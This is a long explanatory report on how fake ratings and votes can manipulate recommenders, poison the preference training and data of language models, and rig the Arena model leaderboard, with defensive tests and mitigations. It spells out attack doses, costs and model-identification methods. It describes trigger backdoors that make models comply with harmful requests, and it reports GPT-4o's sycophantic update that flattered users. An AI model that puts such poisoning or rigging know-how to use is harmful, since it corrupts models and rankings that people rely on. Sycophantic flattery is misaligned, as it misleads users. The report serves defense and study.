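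Language models can also run the attack. Nguyen and colleagues had one model coordinate a group of fake users against a matrix factorization recommender trained on MovieLens data. The attack raised the exposure of unpopular films from 0.18% to 4.0%. With the same number of fake users, random profiles raised it to 0.41% and bandwagon profiles to 0.62%. In separate tests, exposure kept rising as the share of fake users grew from 0.5% to 3%. In the main comparison, the coordinated attack was almost three times as effective as the best earlier attack run by language models, but in another test it was only about a fifth better, so its lead over those earlier attacks is uncertain. Its lead over random and bandwagon profiles is much clearer. A defender who tested only bandwagon profiles would have underestimated the rise in exposure by a factor of about nine.

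### Why new items are the weak point

Ten fake five-star ratings raise the average of an item with 40 ratings from 3.2 stars to 3.56. An item with 4,000 ratings and the same average rises only to about 3.20, and would need 1,000 fake ratings to reach 3.56. The share of a site's users who are fake can be a misleading measure of risk, because ten fake ratings make up a fifth of the first item's total whether the site has ten thousand users or ten million.

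Lam and Riedl found this weakness in recommendations as well as averages. When the site compared users, films with few ratings gained most from the attack, and the number of ratings explained 87% of the variation in how much a film gained. They found no such pattern when the site compared films. New items are also especially tempting to promote because they often sell at a premium.

But an item whose average rating is easy to change isn't always easy to get recommended. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, ten accounts raised the exposure of the most popular 5% of books from 0.67% to 0.97%. For books in the less popular half, exposure rose only from zero to 0.15%. An obscure book has to overtake thousands of others to reach a top-20 list. The most vulnerable items are probably new ones that already resemble something many people like, since a few fake ratings can move them onto a list.

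Lam and Riedl suggest getting early ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers, so that fake ones carry less weight. Another option is to limit each account's influence. Suspiciously good ratings for a new item are not always fake. A longtime MovieLens user was convinced that people were faking ratings of new films, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for evidence and found none.

### When a fake push draws real attention

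In most of these experiments, real users never respond to the recommendations they receive, but on a live site their responses become training data. Suppose ten fake ratings put a film in front of 1,000 people, and 5% of them click. The next version of the model learns from those 50 genuine clicks and may show the film to even more people. This could help explain why the Amazon products studied by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio kept their better search positions for at least two months after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers.

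People also respond to visible popularity, and *Hijacking online reviews* summarizes the best-known experiments. In Music Lab, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had website visitors choose among unfamiliar songs. When visitors could see what others had chosen, the gap between hits and flops widened, and success became harder to predict and less closely tied to a song's appeal. Salganik and Watts (2008) found that even minor early disturbances could become self-fulfilling.

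Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a website an artificial upvote, which led to more positive votes later. Because the comments were chosen at random, the difference must have come from the fake vote rather than from better comments.

Lam and Riedl describe an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their own ratings toward the predicted rating they were shown, whether or not it was accurate. Fake ratings that raise an item's predicted rating can therefore bias honest ratings as well as attract more of them.

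*Hijacking online reviews* (April 2026) simulates the damage one malicious reviewer might do. The simulation has 50 items, each starting with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. The attacker gives five stars to the worst item and one star to the best. Honest users then arrive one at a time, and most prefer to review items with a high displayed average.

When items have no earlier reviews, a single fake five-star review gives the worst item a perfect displayed rating, and the attack does the most damage. If that item has ten honest reviews averaging two stars, the same fake review raises its displayed rating only to about 2.3. In the simulation, the attack increased overall error only slightly when items had five earlier reviews, and hardly at all when they had ten. The researchers also report that the attack's two fake ratings did more harm than an attack on many items at once, because rating everything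 reduces the differences that attract attention.

They then added contrarian users, who prefer to review items with low averages. This reduced the damage, and most of the benefit came from raising the share of contrarians from zero to 10%. Contrarians were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at rescuing the best item. One likely reason is that they avoid whatever looks popular but don't search for buried good items.

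A real site can't choose its users' personalities, but it can show some people items that haven't yet become popular. The simulation may understate the danger because its honest users always give unbiased ratings, so the attack works only by redirecting their attention. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment suggests that the attack could also change real users' opinions.

### What offline tests miss

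Experiments on saved data leave out many obstacles that an attacker would face on a live site. Mao and colleagues list account creation costs, checks on the timing of activity, and systems that detect bots and suspicious networks. On a platform with a million users, a fake share of 0.05% means 500 accounts and 1% means 10,000. The University of Cambridge found that an Amazon phone verification costs $0.12 on average. At that price, verifying those accounts would cost $60 and $1,200. Giving each account a believable history and preventing bans would probably cost much more.

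Offline tests can also make detection look harder than it is. When Zhang and colleagues set a detector to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, hardly better than flagging users at random. But a platform can see devices, payments and login times as well as who clicked on what, so its own detectors might do better.

Offline tests understate the risk in some ways. Researchers often delete items with fewer than five ratings before testing, as Mao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did. This removes the newest items, whose average ratings are the easiest to change. Most tests also train the model on the fake data only once and end before real users can respond to the new recommendations.

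Live recommenders often have several stages. Fake ratings might get a product onto the shortlist, but a later stage could still drop it because of its price or return rate. *The Like Trap* (2026) cites published descriptions of real systems that use similarity and likes, including Twitter's and Pinterest's, but a description of one component isn't enough to predict what users finally see.

A few attacks have targeted live sites. According to Mao and colleagues, Xing and colleagues injected fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon, and Yang and colleagues attacked recommendations on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. Yang and colleagues' work dates from 2017, so it is evidence that the problem can occur outside the laboratory but a poor guide to these sites' current defenses.

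### A test a defender can run

A site can measure its own exposure to fake ratings and clicks more reliably than an outsider can, because it has the full data and the real model. It should run the test on a private copy of the recommender so that no customer sees the results.

1. Copy the data up to a fixed date and keep the new items in. Train the model several times without fakes to see how much the recommendations vary by chance.
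2. Choose test items at several levels of popularity, such as items with fewer than five ratings, about 40 ratings and several thousand. Use at least ten at each level, since individual items can behave very differently.
3. Add 10, 25 and then 100 fake users to separate copies. Start with random, average and bandwagon profiles, then try histories that connect the test item to a popular one.
4. Retrain the model and count how often each test item appears in real users' lists. Use the list length that people actually read. On MovieLens, Lam and Riedl found that half of recommendation searches ended within the first 40 films.
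5. Count separately for groups with similar tastes and for people who recently chose the popular item, because a sitewide average can hide a large effect on a small group.
6. Run the site's fraud filters on the fakes and repeat the count with those that survive. Then add simulated clicks from real users at the site's usual rate, delete all the fakes and retrain, to see how much of the push remains.

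The sample must be large enough to detect rare events. If an item normally appears in 0.1% of lists, it will appear about 10 times in a test on 10,000 users, and chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15. Testing more users or more items reduces this problem.

The defender can then estimate how much the attack would earn and cost. Suppose 40 fake ratings put a new product on 2% of lists, and the site has 100,000 visitors a week. An extra 2,000 people would see the product each week. If 1% of them buy it and the seller earns $8 on each sale, the attack earns $160 a week. At $19.37 for each fake review, the cost in the earlier Amazon example, the seller would spend $775 and break even in about five weeks. If the site doesn't require a purchase and the seller pays only $0.12 to verify each account, the same attack costs less than $5 and breaks even within hours.

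## Testing a language model trained on votes or on data chosen by votes

Fake votes on a chatbot's answers could change anything the chatbot writes, because one model produces all its answers, whereas fake ratings on a film site can change only which films the site recommends. A developer can use votes for preference training or, earlier, to choose the documents the model learns from.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

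Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove a wine stain, sees two answers and picks one. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice, and uses such records to train the model that scores answers, called a reward model. For each comparison, training minimizes this loss, as Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, state it:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

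Here x is the question, y⁺ is the answer the user preferred, y⁻ is the other answer and r is the score. The formula has the same form as the one for clicks in a recommender, so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's.

If 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 prefer the first, the total loss is smallest when the reward model scores the first answer ln(70 ÷ 30), or 0.85, higher than the second. Forty fake votes for the second answer make the result 70 to 70 and reduce that difference to zero. In practice, most comparisons get only one vote, so the reward model has to learn from what the preferred answers have in common, such as a friendly tone.

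Next, the language model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common objective is to maximize:

average score − β × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage, and the penalty β limits that drift. In theory, if training continued until it found the best solution, the odds of one answer over another would be multiplied by e^(score difference ÷ β). When β is small, a slight majority of votes would therefore make the model give the winning answer much more often. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, 1,000 real votes are evenly split between them, and β is 0.1. Adding 53 fake votes for the first answer raises its share of the vote to only 52.5%, but the fully trained model would give that answer 73% of the time. Real training usually stops well before this point.

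Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model. It uses the same kind of loss as reward-model training, but replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began.

### What deployed systems do with votes

The best public account of votes changing a deployed model involves no attack. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

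OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' votes sometimes favor agreeable answers. But how much the votes contributed is unknown, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up votes in this trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that votes were rewarding the wrong behavior. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Fake votes cast during such a trial could also help a bad update pass.

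OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might also make votes harder to fake, since an attacker would have to keep accounts active for longer.

Other developers also train models on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes reward models for binary user feedback. Cursor, which makes coding tools, turns users' responses to its Composer model into reward signals and can release a new version as often as every five hours. This leaves little time to look for fake activity before it affects the model, though a correction can also reach users within hours.

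OpenAI's description leaves out how many votes the company used, how much weight they had and how many could come from one account. An outsider would need these figures to estimate what an attack on ChatGPT would require.

### What one ordinary user could do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could plant false information in a language model with only questions and votes. The user can't write the model's answers, so the model has to produce the false statement before anyone can vote for it. The user therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the answer if it is false and against it if it is true. One false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle.

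The random choice is important because there would be nothing to vote up if the model never wrote the planted false statement, and training on votes would change little if the model always wrote it. GPT-5 wrote it 43% of the time, and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, wrote it 47% and 68% of the time, respectively. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this step and didn't train it.

Most of their training experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a method called KTO, which needs only single votes rather than comparisons. The loss for one vote is:

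1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and z is the model's overall drift. After a thumbs-up, training can lower the loss by making that answer more likely.

In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were fake votes. The researchers then questioned the trained model as another user might, without asking it to choose at random. Some questions offered a choice between the planted answer and a normal one, and others were open-ended.

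| Planted content | Planted answer chosen when offered | Planted content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time for the animal and 34% for the news. The 65% figure comes from a version of the attack that added the question "What is a Wag?" to the request for a random choice. Without that question, the figure was 51%. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so this version may have made the model unsure whether wags exist rather than convinced that they do.

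The insecure code is the most worrying result. The fake votes favored a setting that stops a program from checking a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. Zephyr could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it more common, whereas the animal was entirely new. But the example in the paper is code that connects to the same cryptocurrency exchange as the fake votes did, so the effect may not extend to other websites.

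Planting facts in open-ended answers took far more votes. Even 2,000 fake examples in a set of 5,000 had no clear effect. In a preliminary test with 5,000 fakes among 10,000 examples, 16% of answers contained planted content. The team's poster, *LLM Hypnosis*, reports rates of 11% for the animal and 8% for the news with large volumes of fakes.

Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended results. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a learning rate one-fifth as high and went through the data three times to keep the model from collapsing. Some of the high multiple-choice figures may therefore depend on settings that could not be used to train a working chatbot.

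The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The researchers report planted answers in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones, but it isn't clear whether the 11% is a total or an increase. Either way, it is far below KTO's 51% or 65%, though the researchers call the effects comparable.

The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* claims that one user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes" to a model. The experiments support this for a small model with unprotected training, but the setup differed from a commercial chatbot in several ways. The researchers assembled the votes with a script rather than collecting them from a live service. One attacker supplied 10% of the data in the main tests, and the ordinary examples came from a general dataset, so no honest users voted against the false claims. Nothing filtered the data, although 200 requests to toss a coin about the same animal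 would be easy to find. The votes were also the only reward, whereas OpenAI combines votes with other signals.

### How the effect grows with the dose

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoned preferences on 21 models. One attack rewrote 3% of the preferred answers to mention a particular name or topic, such as Tesla or Starbucks, and added a trigger phrase to the questions. A model with this kind of backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. The attack raised the rate of these mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in the most vulnerable model, but by less than one point in the most resistant. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

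The researchers then varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b, they fitted this formula, in which r is the poisoned share and f is the share of answers that mention Tesla:

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

| Poisoned share | Answers mentioning Tesla, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 19% |
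| 5% | 79% |

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the effect by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but this curve suggests that small doses do little and that the danger grows quickly above 3%. The formula can't hold for much larger doses, since it predicts that 329% of answers would mention Tesla at 6%. It fits some cases poorly even at lower doses, such as mentions of Trump by the same model, where it predicts 189% at 3%.

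Rewriting answers takes more access than a voter has. Another of the team's attacks swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which is closer to fake voting, though it also adds a trigger to the question. Swapping 5% of the comparisons in one dataset, or 3,098 pairs, lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present. Honesty scores fell by 12 points at most, so a defender who tests for only one kind of damage could easily misjudge the attack's effect.

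The effect of poisoned comparisons depends as much on the training method as on how many are poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues swapped preferences to make models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. With DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons made a small model comply 93% of the time, and poisoning 2% made it comply every time. With a separate reward model, poisoning even 5% had almost no effect on its own. The training OpenAI describes is closer to the second method, so experiments with DPO may overstate the risk to ChatGPT.

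A model can also learn to prefer an answer without becoming much more likely to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 10% of the comparisons in DPO training to favor answers with a negative view of AI. The models came to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all the training pairs, but the attack had limited success on new questions. This may be because DPO rewards making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the rejected answer's probability falls from 50% to 5% while the preferred answer's stays at 1%, the preferred answer becomes ten times likelier relative to the rejected one, but users still rarely see it. This could also help explain why Hillel and colleagues found much larger effects on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended factual ones.

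Researchers disagree about whether the number of fake votes matters more than their share. Hillel and colleagues argue that it does. In their test with 100 fake votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them.

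These results can both be right, because votes on other subjects only dilute a false claim, while honest votes on the same subject contradict it. Ten thousand votes about recipes and holiday plans, for example, do little to stop a model from learning false news about the stock market. Suppose 90% of honest voters prefer the true answer in a particular comparison. Eight fake votes are then enough to produce a tie if there are ten honest votes, but it takes 8,000 if there are 10,000. Subjects that get few honest votes are therefore probably the easiest to poison.

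### Popularity as a filter on training data

Votes can also affect a model without preference training if they are used to choose its training documents. In 2019, OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A few fake votes could have lifted a page over that threshold.

Other developers have turned upvotes into preference data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2022) pairs two comments on the same Reddit post and treats the one with the higher score as preferred, provided it wasn't posted before the other, which would have given it more time to collect votes. Researchers still use the dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) tests its defenses on it.

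Popularity was a poor filter for code even without considering fake stars. In tests for SantaCoder, a small coding model released in 2023, training only on files from GitHub projects with at least five stars made the model significantly worse. Dropping a star filter may therefore make a model better as well as safer.

More recent open datasets tend to select pages by their text. FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, keeps web pages that a classifier trained on a language model's ratings scores as educational. Votes can still influence selection indirectly. The quality filter for DataComp-LM, also from 2024, was trained partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. To exploit that filter, an attacker would have to change what kind of writing it scores highly, which would take far more than a few votes on one page. The leading AI companies publish little about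 how they choose training data, so outsiders can't tell how much popularity still affects their choices.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

An attacker gains little by getting a few false or malicious documents past a filter unless a model can learn from a small number of them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that one kind of attack works with far fewer documents than many thousands.

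Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a passage of gibberish, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

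In smaller tests, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further on examples of good answers) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the attacks' success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

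The researchers put the 250 documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past every filter, so the result doesn't show that 250 fake votes can corrupt a large language model. Suppose a developer keeps only web pages with at least three karma, and each poisoned page needs two extra votes. If every page then reached the training data, the attacker would need 500 fake votes that aren't removed. If later checks for quality and duplicates removed three-quarters of the pages, the attacker would need 1,000 pages and 2,000 such votes. The experiment's gibberish would probably fail many quality checks, but subtler text might pass.

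Fake votes are useless to this attacker when the filter ignores votes. Even when the filter uses them, the attacker may have easier routes, such as manipulating Wikipedia, which developers often include in training data anyway. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

The backdoors were also narrow. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so almost nothing in the training data contradicts the pattern that gibberish follows it. An attacker who wants a model to recommend a certain brand of vacuum cleaner has to compete with thousands of honest pages about vacuum cleaners, and the number of poisoned pages needed could well grow with the number of honest ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, or whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model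 into a chatbot.

### Limiting the influence of each vote

The simplest defense is to limit how many votes from one account can enter each round of training. In the main tests by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker cast 200 votes, which would require 40 accounts under a limit of five. The University of Cambridge found that verifying an account on X or Instagram costs a global average of $0.10, so the limit would add only $4 to the attacker's costs. The limit stops a lone user who has one account, but it works against organized attackers only if accounts are expensive or the service can tell that they belong together. Proof of personhood, which allows each human only one account, would make the limit much stronger.

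A limit on each topic might do more. If 200 of the 210 votes on answers about wags come from accounts that have never voted on anything else, the developer can hold those votes back until someone reviews them. This does little harm, because a model rarely needs votes to learn about an obscure subject. The review should come before the developer discards any votes, because a viral news story could produce the same pattern.

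Another approach gives more weight to voters who have been accurate. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this limits a hidden manipulator. Suppose the system has a noisy but unbiased estimate of the right rating, which is wrong by σ on average. An attacker whose ratings differ from that estimate by more than σ on average loses influence compared with honest raters. To avoid this loss, the attacker must keep their ratings within 2σ of the truth on average.

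The method is weak because it limits only a voter's average bias. An attacker who votes honestly 99 times and then tells one lie of size 50σ has an average bias of only 0.5σ, well within the limit. Many accounts could each tell one such lie about the same product. The method also needs a source of unbiased estimates, and a developer who had a good one for every question would have little need for the votes.

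Yang and colleagues try to limit the damage without identifying fake votes at all. For each comparison, they calculate how much training could change if somebody had swapped the preferred and rejected answers:

impact = β × size of the difference between the two answers' features

Features are numbers that describe an answer. A comparison's impact is the same whichever answer won, so an attacker can't disguise a fake by changing the vote. A developer who expects up to 100 swapped votes removes the 100 comparisons with the highest impact or gives them less weight, so any fakes that remain can do less damage.

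This has a drawback even when nobody attacks, because comparisons between very different answers may be the most informative. The mathematical guarantees also apply only to simple models that add up fixed features, so they don't carry over directly to large language models, which learn their own features during training. The tests on more complex models are preliminary.

Some training methods are harder to poison than others. In one test by Fu and colleagues, DPO lost an average of 30 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, while IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, lost 23. A variant of DPO designed to cope with wrong votes barely helped, losing 29. An attacker's votes all push the same way, so they don't partly cancel each other out as random mistakes do.

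The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests combining votes in ways that are harder to manipulate than simple averaging, and asking voters for more than a choice between two answers. If they also had to say whether an answer was wrong, rude or too long, for example, the developer could send claims of factual error to a fact-checker instead of training on them directly.

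### Testing a model for planted behavior

A fixed set of test questions is unlikely to reveal a planted claim. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60% whether or not the model had learned the planted claim that wags were real. After looking at the votes, the developer should write some tests on the subjects where voting has suddenly increased. The questions should be open-ended, like most user questions, because multiple-choice results can exaggerate the effect.

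The most direct test is to train two copies of the model, one with the suspicious votes and one without, and compare their answers. As in the test of a recommender, the developer should train each version several times. The developer also needs enough answers to detect a rare claim. If a planted claim appears in 5% of a model's answers, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one example. If it appears in 1%, a sample of 100 will include none about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 will include none about 5% of the time.

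This comparison takes little computing time for small models. Hillel and colleagues needed less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor for each training run. Testing a smaller model in place of a very large one could give misleading results, however. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, an attack on reward-model training failed completely against the smallest model but succeeded against larger ones. Fu and colleagues also found large differences between models of similar size. A test on a smaller model can therefore show that the votes are dangerous, but not that they are safe for the full model.

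The developer can also measure how vulnerable the model is before an attack happens, by planting 50, then 200, then 1,000 fake votes and checking how many it takes for an invented fact or an unsafe coding habit to appear in the model's answers. It should test at least one obscure subject and one that honest users often vote on, because the number of fake votes needed may differ greatly between them.

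### Does removing the votes undo the effect?

The most reliable way to fix a language model affected by fake votes is to go back to a version saved before those votes arrived and retrain it without them. The new model can still learn from any fake votes that the developer missed.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how useful a saved version of a model can be. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users also lost whatever the update had improved. A company that discovered fake votes a year later would have to discard or repeat far more training.

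Continuing to train the same model on clean data takes less compute but is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how they had planted the backdoor, but they had too few cases to say why.

A backdoor can also seem to disappear while leaving a trace. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the examples of good answers used for fine-tuning, then ran preference training with clean data. The models stopped complying with harmful requests, even when the trigger was present. But when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor returned more strongly than poisoning the preference data alone could explain. One small model did not always comply when they poisoned up to 4% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning alone, or 1% of the preference data alone. It complied every time when they poisoned just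 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22 of them, together with 1% of the preference data. A clean test result after more training therefore doesn't show that a poisoned model is permanently fixed.

Retraining from a saved version can still leave some of the damage if people have already used the poisoned model. Suppose the model told thousands of people that wags live in the jungle, and some of them gave the answer a thumbs-up because it sounded plausible. Those votes are real, so a search for fake accounts won't find them. The developer would also have to remove votes on the poisoned model's answers about wags and any training data it generated about them. This is feasible only if the developer has recorded which version of the model wrote each answer and which votes were used to train each version.

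## Testing a model ranking built from public votes

The best-known public ranking of language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. For each contest, the site picks two models at random and hides their names until the visitor has voted for the better answer. Anyone who wants to vote for a particular model must therefore first work out which answer it wrote.

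### From votes to scores

A plain count of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a score and predicts the result of a contest from the two scores. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, give the formula:

P(A beats B) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. Arena finds the scores that best fit all the votes, using the same kind of loss as reward-model training. It then converts them to the chess rating scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of contests.

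Suppose voters have never compared two models, Ash and Birch, with each other, but have compared each with a third, Cedar, 100 times. Ash beat Cedar 60 times and Birch beat it 64 times. If Cedar's score is 0, Ash's is 400 × log₁₀(60 ÷ 40) = 70 and Birch's is 400 × log₁₀(64 ÷ 36) = 100. Birch ranks higher, and the formula predicts it would beat Ash about 54% of the time.

When the lead is small, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. A model that leads by five rating points should win only 50.7% of contests against the runner-up. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Those were the votes with the most influence on the result, so random errors would affect the ranking much less.

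### What a higher rank is worth

According to Fleisig and colleagues, these rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity a company gets, and decisions about funding. That gives developers a motive to cheat, and outsiders can have one too. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a bet on the site Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model. The bet pays out according to which company tops Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026.

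Someone who has placed such a bet needs the fake votes to last only until noon. Castle gives an example from music. In June 2026, a song topped Spotify's daily US chart until Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved it down to fourth. By then, the betting site Kalshi had paid out on the original chart. No public evidence links the streams to a bettor.

### Recognizing anonymous models

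In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could recognize a model from its answers. Asking "Who are you?" worked over 90% of the time, but Arena already discarded votes when an answer mentioned a model's name, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words models used when answering the same question. With the best questions, it distinguished the target from other models with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. Answer length alone gave 63% to 78% accuracy in the examples they report, compared with 50% for guessing.

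Researchers simulated an attack on a private copy of about 1.7 million votes, with no defenses in place. The attacker voted only when it spotted the target model and skipped every other contest.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Contests viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd (demotion) | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

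According to the paper's summary, an attack takes roughly a thousand votes, but most of the work is viewing contests, about 65 for every vote.

A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong most of the times it flags the target, because the target rarely appears. With about 130 models, only about 15 contests in 1,000 include it. The detector would catch about 14 of those but wrongly flag about 49 others. The vote counts in the table equal only about 1.5% of the contests, so they seem to leave out these mistaken votes. Such votes would probably have little effect on the target's rank, but they would give Arena more odd voting to detect.

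### Votes on other contests

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require waiting for the target model to appear. Arena had over 190 models by then, so any given model appeared in only about 1% of contests. The attacker tries to identify both models in every contest, then casts whichever vote most helps the target, even if the target isn't one of the two.

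In the earlier example, Ash would need 12 more wins over Cedar to overtake Birch. But seven fake votes for Cedar over Birch would also put Ash first, even though none of them involve Ash. They would change Birch's record to 64 wins and 43 losses and lower its score from 100 to 69, just below Ash's 70. In a larger ranking, fake votes can also help Ash by making Cedar look stronger, because Ash's past wins over Cedar then count for more.

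In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model by about 10 places on average when the attacker voted in every contest. The model rose about four places when the attacker voted only in contests that included it. It still rose five or six places when it appeared in none of the new contests.

In the paper's most striking demonstration, rigging raised the model Phi-3-small by 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place without rigging. Min and colleagues also report that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but by less.

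These tests assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to identify the models with a trained classifier. Four target models rose two to nine places when the attacker had the past votes, and one to four places when the attacker had only the public scores.

A model can jump many places with a small change in score if the models are close together. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far rigged votes could lift a model was the number of rivals up to 50 points above it. Models near the top were harder to move. Gaining one place at the top may therefore be harder, and worth more, than gaining 15 places in a crowded middle.

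Rankings with more votes also take more rigged votes to move. In tests on about 100,000 votes, Fleisig and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 rigged votes to raise a model two or three places, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's text ranking has over 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take up to 100,000 rigged votes. This fits reasonably well with Huang and colleagues' simulation, where moving from second to first took 45,000 contests, or 2.7% of the total. Arena's coding and search rankings have closer to 100,000 votes, so they are probably much easier to move.

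Fleisig and colleagues also found two attacks that need no dishonest votes:

- **Choosing the questions.** An attacker can keep asking questions that suit the target and then vote for whichever answer is better. In one simulation, up to 10,000 extra contests in Hungarian moved a model from 33rd to 18th.
- **Adding other models.** If the target beats a certain model more reliably than its rivals do, adding copies of that model helps the target. Ten copies lifted one model from 19th to 4th, though a site can prevent this by refusing near-identical entries.

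### What the defenses cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defenses. Their published summary lists bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and detection of malicious users as already in place, with logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) on the way. The full paper estimates an attack's cost as:

accounts needed × price of an account + contests × cost of each contest + cost of the detector

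The table applies this to the 45,000 contests needed to move from second to first. The assumptions are a limit of 100 contests per account and a price of $0.002 per solved CAPTCHA. The price per account is $0.10, which is what the University of Cambridge found for verifying an X or Instagram account.

| Defense | What the attacker pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training the detector | $440 |
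| Login and a limit per account | 450 accounts | $45 extra |
| CAPTCHA for every contest | 45,000 puzzles | $90 extra |
| No repeated questions | Training a detector for each of 45,000 questions | $99,000 |

Only the last of these looks expensive enough to deter a determined attacker, and Min and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate is far too high. Their classifier also recognized models from answers to questions not in its training data. In a small test with three models on the real site, it correctly identified the model behind 22 to 30 of every 30 such answers. An attacker could therefore reuse one classifier for many new questions instead of paying $2.20 to train one for each.

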